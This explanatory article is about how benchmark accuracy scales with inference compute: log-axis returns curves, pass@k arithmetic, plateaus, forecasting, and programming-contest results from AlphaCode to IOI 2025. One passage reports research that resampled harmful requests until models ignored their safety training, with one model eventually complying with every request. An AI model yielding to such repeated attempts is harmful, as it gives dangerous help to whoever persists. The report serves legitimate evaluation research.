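# How much accuracy extra inference compute buys, across tasks and model generations

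## What a returns curve shows and how to read one

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. Researchers also call it test-time compute, to distinguish it from training compute, which goes into creating the model before anyone uses it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word, and each token requires a large amount of arithmetic. Longer answers therefore take more compute, and writing out pages of working before the answer takes even more.

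Until 2024 this hardly mattered to most users. In *RL for LLMs*, his lecture slides for a Stanford course, Noam Brown (2026) of OpenAI puts the price of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a penny. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which they train, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that prove correct), to write a long chain of thought before answering. In Brown's rough history, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, the company's mathematical-olympiad system for hours, and today's scaffolds (programs that call a model repeatedly) for days or weeks.

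Researchers measure the effect of extra inference compute and usually report it as a returns curve, which plots a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) against the amount of compute it was given.

### Ways of spending more

The most direct way to use more inference compute is a longer chain of thought. Users control its length through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, came with five levels, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis lists as non-reasoning, low, medium, high and xhigh. These labels don't specify a number of tokens, and "high" on one model can mean several times as many tokens as "high" on another.

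A second way is to ask the same question many times. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines the basic measure, pass@1, as the probability of completing a task on the first attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a problem one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Someone still has to identify the correct attempt. A test suite can do that for a computer program. Exam questions usually rely on a majority vote over the answers, but the most common answer can be wrong, and according to Brown, voting stops helping before 100 samples.

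Agents offer a third way to spend more compute. An agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next, and more compute lets it take more turns. Evaluators normally cap the loop with a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used two limits that are easy to confuse. They capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens for each call to the model, within a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens for the whole attempt. In one of their two test conditions, they also gave oracle feedback, meaning they told the model whether each answer it submitted was correct. This helps the model a lot, so a curve measured with it doesn't predict performance on tasks where nobody knows the answer yet.

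*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides inference compute into serial compute (one longer attempt, in which the agent can explore and fix its mistakes) and parallel compute (several shorter, independent attempts). The same million tokens may produce different scores depending on which way they are used.

### The o1 chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, contains the chart that made returns curves famous. Its vertical axis shows pass@1 accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its horizontal axis shows test-time compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. The points rise in a nearly straight line. A second panel shows a similar rise against training compute.

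OpenAI printed no numbers on the horizontal axis, so readers could see that more thinking helped but not how much thinking it took or what it cost. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, later recovered part of the scale in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He measured the axis and found that it spans almost exactly a factor of 100, over which accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80%. He also found a version of the chart on which OpenAI had printed relative numbers, and they agree with his measurement.

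The slope of the curve is the number of percentage points the score gains for each tenfold increase in inference compute. Here the score rises 60 points over two tenfold increases, so the slope is 30 points per tenfold increase. Ord regards this as a common figure for reasoning-heavy benchmarks, but notes that for some combinations of model, method and benchmark, scores rise more slowly or stop short of 80%.

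The same announcement allows a rough comparison with parallel sampling. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem and 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples. It reached 93% when OpenAI drew 1,000 samples and ranked them with a learned scoring function. From one sample to 1,000, accuracy rises about 6 points per tenfold increase in samples, a fifth of the slope on the chart. This comparison overstates the advantage of a longer chain of thought, though, because sampling starts from 74%, where few points are left to gain and the unsolved problems are presumably the hardest.

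### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) criticises such charts for their logarithmic horizontal axis, on which a straight line means that constant gains need exponentially growing compute. Scientists often put the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis instead, as in charts of Moore's law, where a straight line means that transistor counts keep doubling. On a returns curve, the line is S = a + b·log₁₀(C), where S is the score, C is compute and b is the slope, so C = 10^((S − a)/b). If each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points and a score of 20% takes one unit, then 50% takes ten units and 80% takes a hundred.

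Ord adds that exponential cost is the usual mark of brute force, of trying the same basic thing over and over. Repeated guessing does in fact produce a similar line. The day after OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the organisation behind a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared the o1 chart with an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt. He had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checked them automatically against the worked examples that come with it. This reached 43%, and when he varied the number of candidates, accuracy again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. (Why guessing should give this shape is a matter of how difficulty varies across the problems in a test.)

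So the straight o1 line is weak evidence that o1 did better than brute force. Ord guessed that it did, but he thought OpenAI's published data gave little support for that guess and no way to tell how much better.

His arithmetic is correct, but how discouraging it is depends on the starting price, which the shape of the line doesn't show. A score can't pass 100%, so the exponential growth in cost has a limit, and most of the improvement may take a hundredfold increase. If the cheapest answer costs a tenth of a cent, that increase brings it to ten cents, which few users would mind. A $50 answer would rise to $5,000, making the same gains close to useless.

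The Forethought essay also describes two forms of real progress. One is a higher plateau, the part of the curve where more compute adds almost nothing. If older systems levelled off at 40% and a new one levels off at 80%, no amount of extra compute would have let the old ones match it. The other is a steeper slope. Ord compares this to alpha-beta pruning, a classic refinement of game-playing programs that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. The compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent, which would double the slope on a logarithmic axis.

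He gives less weight to a leftward shift of the whole curve, which means the new model matches the old one's scores with a constant fraction of the compute. On a curve that rises 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model that needs a third as much compute scores about 14 points higher at the same budget, which is not trivial. But that gain stays at 14 points along the straight part of the curve and shrinks to nothing on the plateau. The gain from a steeper slope grows with compute. Two curves that start from the same score, with slopes of 10 and 20 points per tenfold increase, are 10 points apart after a tenfold increase and 20 points apart after a hundredfold one.

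The size of the shift also matters, and Ord and Brown give very different figures for it. In January 2025, Ord expected the cost of a given result to fall about fourfold a year. Brown suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 a year later. A 10,000-fold leftward shift like that would move most tasks from out of reach to routine, whatever happened to the slope.

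Ord argues that two models' curves can be compared only if they overlap along the horizontal axis. The first published curves for o1 and o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not overlap. Ord would also like the chart to include lines for brute-force guessing and human performance.

### What goes on the horizontal axis

"Compute" on a chart can mean tokens, dollars, elapsed time or arithmetic operations, and a model can look efficient by one measure and inefficient by another.

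Tokens are the easiest unit to count and the most common choice, but their size varies because each model family splits text with its own tokenizer. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, ran ten tokenizers over the same passages. Between the extremes, the number of characters per token differed by some 20 to 50% on ordinary prose, code and web pages, and by 100% on strings of digits. They call the rule that a token is about three-quarters of a word an oversimplification. On a logarithmic axis, a 50% error is less than a fifth of a tenfold step, so it can reverse a small difference between models but seldom a large one. The problem mostly disappears within a model family. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports an experiment in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, gave identical token counts on all 31 test texts, which he took as a sign that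 they share a tokenizer.

A worse problem is that a token axis hides how much more computation a large model uses per token than a small one. The total also depends on which tokens are counted. McFadyen and colleagues count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. In a long agent run, the model rereads its own history at each step, so this total can be many times the output alone.

Measuring compute in dollars roughly corrects for model size and allows comparison with the wages of a person doing the same work. But a price includes the seller's margin, so a company can cut it without changing the model. Prices also fall over time, so dollar curves from different years can't be compared without adjustment.

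Elapsed time measures how long a user waits. In ARC Prize's first test, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored practically the same on the public puzzles, 21.2% and 21%, but o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle and Claude took 0.3. Elapsed time doesn't reflect the amount of parallel work, however. A thousand simultaneous attempts finish about when the slowest one does, but cost a thousand times as much as one attempt. Brown says a chain of thought is inherently serial, so waiting time eventually limits it, while taking the best of many samples is quicker but uses compute less efficiently. Sellers can also change the speed without changing the underlying model, as in the "fast" and "priority" modes SemiAnalysis describes.

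The number of arithmetic operations is the closest measure of inference compute, and it doesn't depend on prices, tokenizers or hardware speed. But counting operations requires knowing the model's size and design, which the leading developers keep secret, so outsiders can rarely use this measure on the axis for the models they most want to compare.

No single axis is clearly best, and Brown recommends plotting score against both compute and time. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, he argues that single-number benchmarks obscure both capability and trends that matter for safety. The safety concern, according to his slides, is that evaluators typically test for dangerous abilities at under $100, while a determined state could spend $10 million.

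### Two models whose ranking reverses

An invented example shows what a single number loses. Models A and B take the same test at four budgets per question.

| Budget per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 50% | 30% |
| $1 | 60% | 50% |
| $10 | 64% | 70% |
| $100 | 65% | 80% |

A is ahead at $1 and behind at $10. If the curves are straight between those two budgets on a logarithmic axis, they cross at about $4.20. An evaluator who tests only at $1 and another who tests only at $10 will publish opposite rankings, even though both measured correctly.

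METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, lists ways to summarise such curves. One is the score at fixed spending, which is the ordinary benchmark result. At $1, A scores 10 points higher than B. This measure works well if the curves flatten early, but poorly if they are still rising at the chosen budget. Another is the spending needed to reach a fixed score. A reaches 50% for $0.10 and B for $1, so A is ten times cheaper at that score. B reaches 70% for $10, but A never does, because its curve levels off around 65%. A third is the slope, which METR covers under returns to expenditure. Between $1 and $10, A gains 4 points and B gains 20.

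A buyer who knows what a correct answer is worth can also use what METR calls expenditure-adjusted score. If a correct answer is worth $20, the best choice among the four budgets is A at $1, which has an expected value of $12, or $11 after subtracting the dollar spent. If a correct answer is worth $1,000, the best choice is B at $100.

Slopes need care because percentage points are not equal units of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises this objection to every measure of AI progress that relies on benchmark scores. A ten-point gain looks the same on the chart whether it came from easy questions or hard ones. METR also observes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be far more useful than going from 40% to 45%. It offers an alternative scale, −log₁₀(1 − p) for reliability p, on which 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and each further nine adds 1.

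Most misreadings of a curve happen at its right-hand end. If the score is still rising when the test stops, as B's is at $100, the last point is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI stresses. A flat end is also ambiguous. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau can occur because a turn limit or timeout stopped the model.

The left-hand end of the curve has a less obvious problem. Many curves for agents come from long runs that the evaluator reads off at intermediate points, so "the score at $1" is the score for what the agent had finished after spending the first dollar of a much larger budget. An agent that knew it had only a dollar might have worked differently, by submitting a rough answer early. METR holds that reading off a long run matches running the agent on the smaller budget only if the run depends on what has already happened and not on what the agent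 expects to happen later. It says that nobody yet knows how large the difference is in practice. Where the difference is large, the curve understates performance at small budgets and looks steeper than it should.

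## Why curves look straight and then flatten

A straight line on a logarithmic axis can describe only part of a returns curve. If the line on OpenAI's o1 chart continued for another tenfold increase in compute, accuracy would rise from 80% to an impossible 110%. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that such curves usually look straight between about 20% and 80% but are S-shaped over a wider range.

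### Four formulas

Four formulas are common in work on returns curves. The table shows the scores each one gives at other amounts of compute when it is fitted to the two ends of the o1 chart, 20% at one unit of compute and 80% at a hundred.

| Form | Formula | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | S = a + b·log₁₀(C) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 110% |
| Logistic in log compute | S = M / (1 + (C₀/C)^n) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
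| Power law in the failure rate | 1 − S = A·C^(−β) | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Saturating exponential | S = M·(1 − e^(−cC)) | 20% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

M is the ceiling (100% in the logistic row, 80% in the last one), C₀ is the compute at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and the other letters are constants that set the height and steepness.

Between 20% and 80%, the logistic curve stays within 1.7 points of the straight line. One question on a 15-question AIME is worth 6.7 points, so the o1 chart can't show which one fits better. The difference matters only outside that range, where the logistic curve flattens and the straight line eventually goes below 0% or above 100%.

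If the failure rate follows a power law, each tenfold increase in compute divides failures by the same factor, 2 in this example. This is the form that gives a straight line on the "nines of reliability" scale. It suits the top of a curve, where going from 98% to 99% halves the failures, but in the middle it bends too early to match the o1 points. The saturating exponential fits those points worst. It climbs from 20% to 80% of its ceiling within about a sevenfold increase in compute, so it can't produce a steady rise over a hundredfold increase.

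METR also lists a power law in the score itself, which makes sense for scores with no upper limit, such as how much faster a program runs. It adds that there may be no consistent relationship.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plots accuracy against arithmetic operations per question for 19 open reasoning models. On every benchmark, accuracy rises in a straight line and then flattens. The curve flattens below 10^16 operations on the easier mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, and at a much higher number on AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. But each model answered in a single pass, so the curve compares different models, and some of the rise presumably comes from larger models rather than longer thinking.

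*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) varies the budget within a model, which is the cleaner test. It covers DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B at 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens, on 60 AIME problems. The gain from each extra 500 tokens shrinks and then turns negative beyond 12,000. None of the four formulas can fall as compute grows, so none fits that last stretch. (One problem in 60 is worth 1.7 points, though, so a small drop could be chance.)

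### From one problem to a whole test

For repeated attempts, the shape of the curve follows from arithmetic alone. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Plotted against k on a logarithmic axis, this is a steep S-curve centred near k = 1/p, where the chance of success is about 63%. A problem with p a tenth as large has a curve of almost the same shape, shifted right to about ten times as many attempts.

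A benchmark's score curve is the average of many such curves, so its shape depends on where those curves are centred. The table compares a single problem with three invented tests.

| Problems in the test | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One problem with p = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | ~100% | ~100% |
| p even on an ordinary scale, 0 to 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
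| p even on a log scale, 0.0001 to 1 | 11% | 32% | 56% | 80% | 98% |
| The same, but problems with p below 0.01 are impossible | 11% | 31% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

The third row is close to a straight line. There are as many problems with p between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, and the same goes for each of the four tenfold steps. Every tenfold increase in attempts therefore brings about a quarter of the test within reach. To get the formula, average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the density 1/(p·ln 10,000). Except near the ceiling, the result is almost exactly (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / ln 10,000. The sum in brackets is close to ln k + 0.58, so

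pass@k ≈ 6% + 25%·log₁₀(k).

If the p values are spread evenly over D tenfold steps, accuracy rises by 100/D points per tenfold increase in compute. If longer thinking worked like repeated attempts, o1's slope of 30 would mean a spread of about 3.3 steps. That spread is plausible for a mathematics exam, but it is weak evidence about how o1 works, because other processes could produce the same line.

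The other formulas come from other mixes of p. If every problem had the same p, pass@k would follow a saturating exponential. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 on an ordinary scale, as in the second row, pass@k is exactly k/(k + 1). This is a logistic curve in log k, and its failure rate, 1/(k + 1), is very nearly a power law once k is large. So a good fit to one of these formulas mainly describes how difficulty varies across the test for that model.

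### What the sampling data look like

The best-known measurements of repeated sampling predate reasoning models. *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) drew 10,000 answers per problem from two Llama 3 models on four mathematics and programming benchmarks. It also used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to make 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. The share of issues solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, or about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts.

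Brown and colleagues fitted the formula pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b), with a and b both negative. When pass@k is close to 100%, the failure rate approximately follows a power law in k. At lower scores, the pass@k curve can look almost straight on a logarithmic axis, as it did for the Llama 3 and Gemma models. The formula fitted most models and tasks well, but it fitted Llama-3-8B-Instruct poorly on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proofs. Brown and colleagues concede that it is less exact than the scaling laws for training compute.

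They also found that the S-curves for models from the same family have about the same slope but different horizontal positions. This would happen if a stronger model multiplied the success rate on every hard problem by roughly the same factor, which Ord describes as shifting the curve to the left.

The failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with k, much faster than the power law seen in the average across problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that test whether models can be made to ignore their safety training. Failure rates on individual problems did fall exponentially, while the averages mostly followed power laws.

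"How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?" attributes the power law to the hardest problems. It proves that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b) only if the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p behaves like p^(b − 1) near p = 0. A smaller b means more very hard problems and slower improvement. Llama 3 8B Instruct is an exception that supports this explanation. It complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of very hard cases, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

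It is less clear why benchmarks should have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form neat curves. If so, some of the regularity in published returns curves comes from how people build and choose tests, and a practical workload may not show it.

### One long chain of thought

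A chain of thought can build on its earlier steps, so the formula for independent attempts doesn't obviously apply. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models a chain of thought as a search through skills. A task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step, the model has probability r of both finding the right next skill and applying it correctly. A failed step uses tokens but doesn't undo earlier progress.

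The chance of finishing within T steps is the chance of at least m successes in T trials, each with success probability r. This equals I_r(m, T − m + 1), where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. The average number of steps needed is m/r. If the task requires one skill (m = 1), the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − r)^T, the same curve as for repeated attempts.

Tasks that require more skills have steeper curves. In one example from Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, a task requires 100 skills, r is 0.05 and each step takes 25 tokens, so the average solution takes 50,000 tokens. By the formula, the model finishes less than 2% of the time with 40,000 tokens and more than 97% of the time with 60,000. Because accuracy on a single long task rises this sharply, a straight line for a whole benchmark again needs tasks of varied difficulty. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive accuracy that rises linearly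 with the logarithm of inference tokens when they link the skills to a model of training in which advanced skills depend on simpler ones.

In this model, thinking could be far better than brute force and still produce the same kind of curve on a logarithmic chart. Suppose a task requires five skills and r is 0.2. A chain that keeps its progress needs 25 steps on average. Independent five-step attempts succeed only if every step goes right, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125, so they need over 15,000 steps on average. Both methods give an S-curve, but the chain's curve is further left because it needs over 600 times fewer steps.

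That advantage depends on mistakes doing no lasting harm. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues consider an opposite case, in which a failure at the first step ruins everything after it. The probability of success then stays equal to the probability of getting the first step right, however long the chain gets, and only separate attempts can raise it. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between.

Their formula for compute gives another reason why curves flatten when the horizontal axis shows arithmetic operations. Part of the compute grows with the square of the chain's length, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Where that part dominates, ten times the compute produces only about three times as many tokens, so a line that is straight when plotted against tokens has half the slope when plotted against operations.

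### Where plateaus come from

Some problems are out of a model's reach in practice. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, an older open family, on the CodeContests programming problems, and all eight scored zero after 10,000 attempts per problem. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts is still compatible with a per-attempt success probability p of up to about 0.0003. A model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem, so this kind of ceiling is a limit on how many attempts anyone can run.

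Faulty marking can also hold a score down. In the sample of 128 GSM8K problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct missed only one after 10,000 attempts at each, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. Of 122 CodeContests problems with known Python solutions, 35 had correct solutions that failed the official tests, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. Marking errors can also push scores up. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. With enough attempts, a wrong program may pass such tests by luck, though removing those problems changed their results little.

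A much larger loss occurs when nobody can check the answers. On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and for 98.44% with 10,000. Yet over that range, the largest improvement from any method of choosing a final answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A plateau is expected with majority voting, because more votes identify the model's most common answer more reliably but don't change it. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is right.

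*Scaling over Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). On GPQA, the smaller one produced a correct answer at least once in 32 samples for 96.5% of questions, but its majority vote was right for only 39.4%, the same as with four samples. Guessing is a simpler explanation for the steep rise in the first figure than the paper's, which is that GPQA rewards exploring varied solutions. With four options per question, random answers would include the right one 68% of the time in four tries and 90% in eight. The model's figures were 71.7% and 85.4%, so pass@k at large k means very little on multiple-choice tests.

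Serial compute has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues also had the models reconsider their answers for up to 32 rounds. On AIME 2024, the smaller model reached the right answer in some round for 70% of the problems but often changed it later, and its final accuracy was 30%, the same as without reconsidering.

Finally, a curve can flatten because the model stops using more tokens even though the limit keeps rising. A turn limit or timeout may cut the run short, as McFadyen and colleagues warn, or the model may finish by itself. In the skill model, average token use is roughly the smaller of the token limit and the number of tokens the task needs. If a typical task needs 50,000 tokens, raising the limit from 100,000 to a million adds almost no compute, so the curve is flat over that range. Plotting accuracy against tokens used instead of tokens allowed would show this.

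### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

The last two rows of the table of invented tests show why extrapolation is hard. With ten attempts per problem, the two tests score 32% and 31%, a difference that sampling noise would easily hide. With 1,000 attempts, one scores 80% and the other 50%. A problem with p = 0.001 has a 99% chance of producing no success in ten attempts, so a run that short can rarely distinguish it from an impossible one. Any forecast therefore depends on an assumption about how many very hard problems there are.

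Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested several such assumptions in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They took existing sets of 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, hid most of the data, and predicted pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts from the rest. In their main comparison, the forecasts used 10,000 attempts across all problems, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem.

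The most common method, a straight-line fit with logarithms on both axes, did worst and often predicted pass rates above 100%. One reason is that the regression treats neighbouring points on a pass@k curve as independent, although they come from the same samples. Another is that the early part of the curve can follow a different law from the later part. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It drops from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten, and a power law through those two points predicts 0.5% at 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 5%, because by then nearly all the remaining failures come from the second term, which shrinks slowly.

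Schaeffer and colleagues proposed first fitting the distribution of p across problems, then computing the curve from it. On synthetic data, this cut the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that the method consistently underestimated success at large k. Their version assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family for quantities between 0 and 1, and fits it directly to the counts of successes and failures. It also allocates more of the sampling budget to the hardest problems, because distinguishing p = 0.25 from p = 0.75 hardly affects the forecast. The new method gave the most accurate predictions across the models and datasets they tried.

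So with a reliable checker, it is feasible to forecast the effect of one or two tenfold increases in the number of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers need to forecast several tenfold increases further, and that the study's data can't measure success rates below one in 10,000. The true success rates per problem (p) may also not follow a beta distribution, in which case more samples per problem would not remove the forecast error.

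The test by Wang and colleagues is weaker, although it uses reasoning models. For each MATH-500 problem, they used the saturating exponential to predict how many samples were worth taking. For parallel samples, the predictions correlated with the observed numbers at 0.77 and 0.80 for their two models. But they estimated each problem's p from the same 32 samples that showed where the plateau was, so they did not predict a large run from a small one. For repeated rethinking, their estimate of p, as printed, is higher for problems that took more rounds to solve, when it should be lower.

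A single saturating exponential also doesn't describe a whole test in their data. On AIME 2024, the smaller model's chance of at least one correct answer was 30% with one sample, 60% with eight and 80% with 32. An exponential that starts at 30% and levels off at 80% would have reached 78% at eight samples. A mix of easy and hard problems would produce the slower climb.

Extrapolation is even riskier for longer chains of thought. The method of Kazdan and colleagues assumes independent attempts with a fixed p, so it doesn't apply to a model that learns from its earlier attempts or from error messages. Accuracy can also start to fall as the chain gets longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* reports that earlier studies typically stopped at 8,000 tokens, while its own accuracy curves peak at 12,000. A formula fitted only up to 8,000 tokens would have predicted further gains beyond 12,000, where accuracy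 fell.

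## Developers' results in competitive programming, from AlphaCode to the 2025 olympiad

Repeated sampling depends most on an easy way to check answers, which programming contests provide. Each problem describes a task in words and gives a few example inputs with their correct outputs. Contestants submit a program, and a server runs it on a larger set of hidden tests and reports whether it passed. The rules limit or penalise wrong submissions, so a system that writes thousands of candidate programs must also select a few to submit, including a correct one. More samples help with selection only if the system can tell good candidates from bad ones.

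### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

DeepMind's AlphaCode, which predates reasoning models, wrote programs directly, without a chain of thought. Few of its programs were correct, so it generated many. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted up to ten. With one try, AlphaCode solved close to 0% of problems. The largest model, with 41 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 16.9% with a thousand programs and 31.8% with a million.

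To choose which ten programs to submit, AlphaCode ran them all on the example tests and discarded the failures, about 99% of the total, which could still leave tens of thousands. The full version then ran the survivors on new inputs from a separate model and grouped the programs whose outputs matched. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, because correct programs tend to behave alike while incorrect ones can fail in many ways. With grouping, the solve rate was 21.0% with a thousand programs, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million. Each tenfold increase added 4.4 points on average, but the last added only 2.4.

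Without filtering by the example tests, AlphaCode's solve rate stayed flat however many programs it wrote, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no more likely to include a correct one than ten picked from a hundred. If one program in 10,000 is correct, for example, ten random submissions succeed 0.1% of the time. Correct programs all pass the example tests, so if the tests remove 99% of the pool, one in 100 of the remaining programs is correct, as if the model were a hundred times more likely to write a correct program. Ten random submissions from the remaining programs then succeed 9.6% of the time.

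Larger models also had steeper curves. Without grouping, a one-billion-parameter version rose from 12.4% to 24.2% between a thousand and a million programs. That is 3.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in programs, compared with 5.0 for the largest model. Each program from a larger model takes more compute, but Li and colleagues found that larger models eventually do better even at equal sampling compute.

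In simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average. Lifting the ten-submission limit improved its average ranking only to the top 48.8% and raised the average number of submissions per solved problem from 2.4 to 28.8.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar procedure built on Gemini Pro, a much stronger general-purpose model. AlphaCode 2 again generated up to a million programs per problem. Filtering with the example tests removed about 95%, leaving an average of 50,000 per problem. The system kept the ten largest groups, and a second model picked the most promising program from each. On 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% within ten submissions, compared with 25% for AlphaCode.

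AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's result with a million. Its solve rate rose from 25% at 100 programs to 43% at a million, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase. AlphaCode gained nearly the same amount, 4.4 points, on the CodeContests validation set. Most of the progress was therefore a reduction in the number of programs needed for the same result, by a factor of 10,000. The reduction in compute is presumably smaller, because Gemini Pro probably uses more compute per program. Better selection can't explain much of the reduction in programs, because if 5% of 100 programs pass the example tests, the system can submit all of the roughly five that remain.

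### o1-ioi and o3 at the 2024 olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks with their own points, and contestants keep their best result on each subtask. They may submit up to 50 programs per problem, with no penalty for wrong ones.

OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming. Like the human contestants, the system had ten hours for the contest and 50 submissions per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives the number of candidate programs as 10,000 per subtask in one passage and 10,000 per problem in another. OpenAI grouped the programs by their outputs on 256 generated inputs, then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. It tuned the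 ranking weights on problems from earlier olympiads.

OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, using an elaborate procedure to select 50 submissions per problem. Choosing the 50 at random would have averaged 156 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the model scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection procedure recovered only 57 of the 206 points between random choice and the relaxed limit.

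OpenAI later gave the same problems to its next model, o3, and dropped most of this procedure. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most inference compute. o3 scored 395.64, more than o1-ioi had with 200 times as many submissions. The contest took place after o3's training cut-off, and OpenAI searched the training data for the problems and did not find them.

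Part of the explanation is that o3 did more of the checking inside its chain of thought. On problems where correctness was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small random inputs and compared the answers. The o1-ioi pipeline made similar comparisons, but only after it had collected finished programs, so it could only rank a bad one lower. A model that finds a mismatch while still reasoning can repair the program and keep the rest of its work. In the skill model of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, a chain that preserves its progress has this same advantage.

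The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 doesn't establish that using tokens for longer reasoning improves results more than using them for additional samples. OpenAI reported how many programs each system wrote but not how many tokens they took. If o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs per problem and o3 wrote 1,024, o3's chains of reasoning could have been almost ten times as long for the same total. o3 also still used a lot of parallel compute, at 1,024 attempts per problem. It had received more reinforcement learning as well, and how that affects the slope of accuracy against inference compute is a separate question.

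The effect of selection is easier to see in OpenAI's Codeforces simulations. On the site's rating scale, which works like a chess rating, o1-ioi reached 1807 without selection, 2092 after rejecting programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full selection procedure. Simple filtering on the public tests therefore accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without a hand-built selection procedure.

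### IOI and ICPC in 2025

At IOI 2025, OpenAI's system scored 533.29 out of 600. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, only five of the 330 human contestants did better. The system had the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It combined several general-purpose reasoning models, none trained specifically for the olympiad, and used another model and a basic heuristic to choose what to submit.

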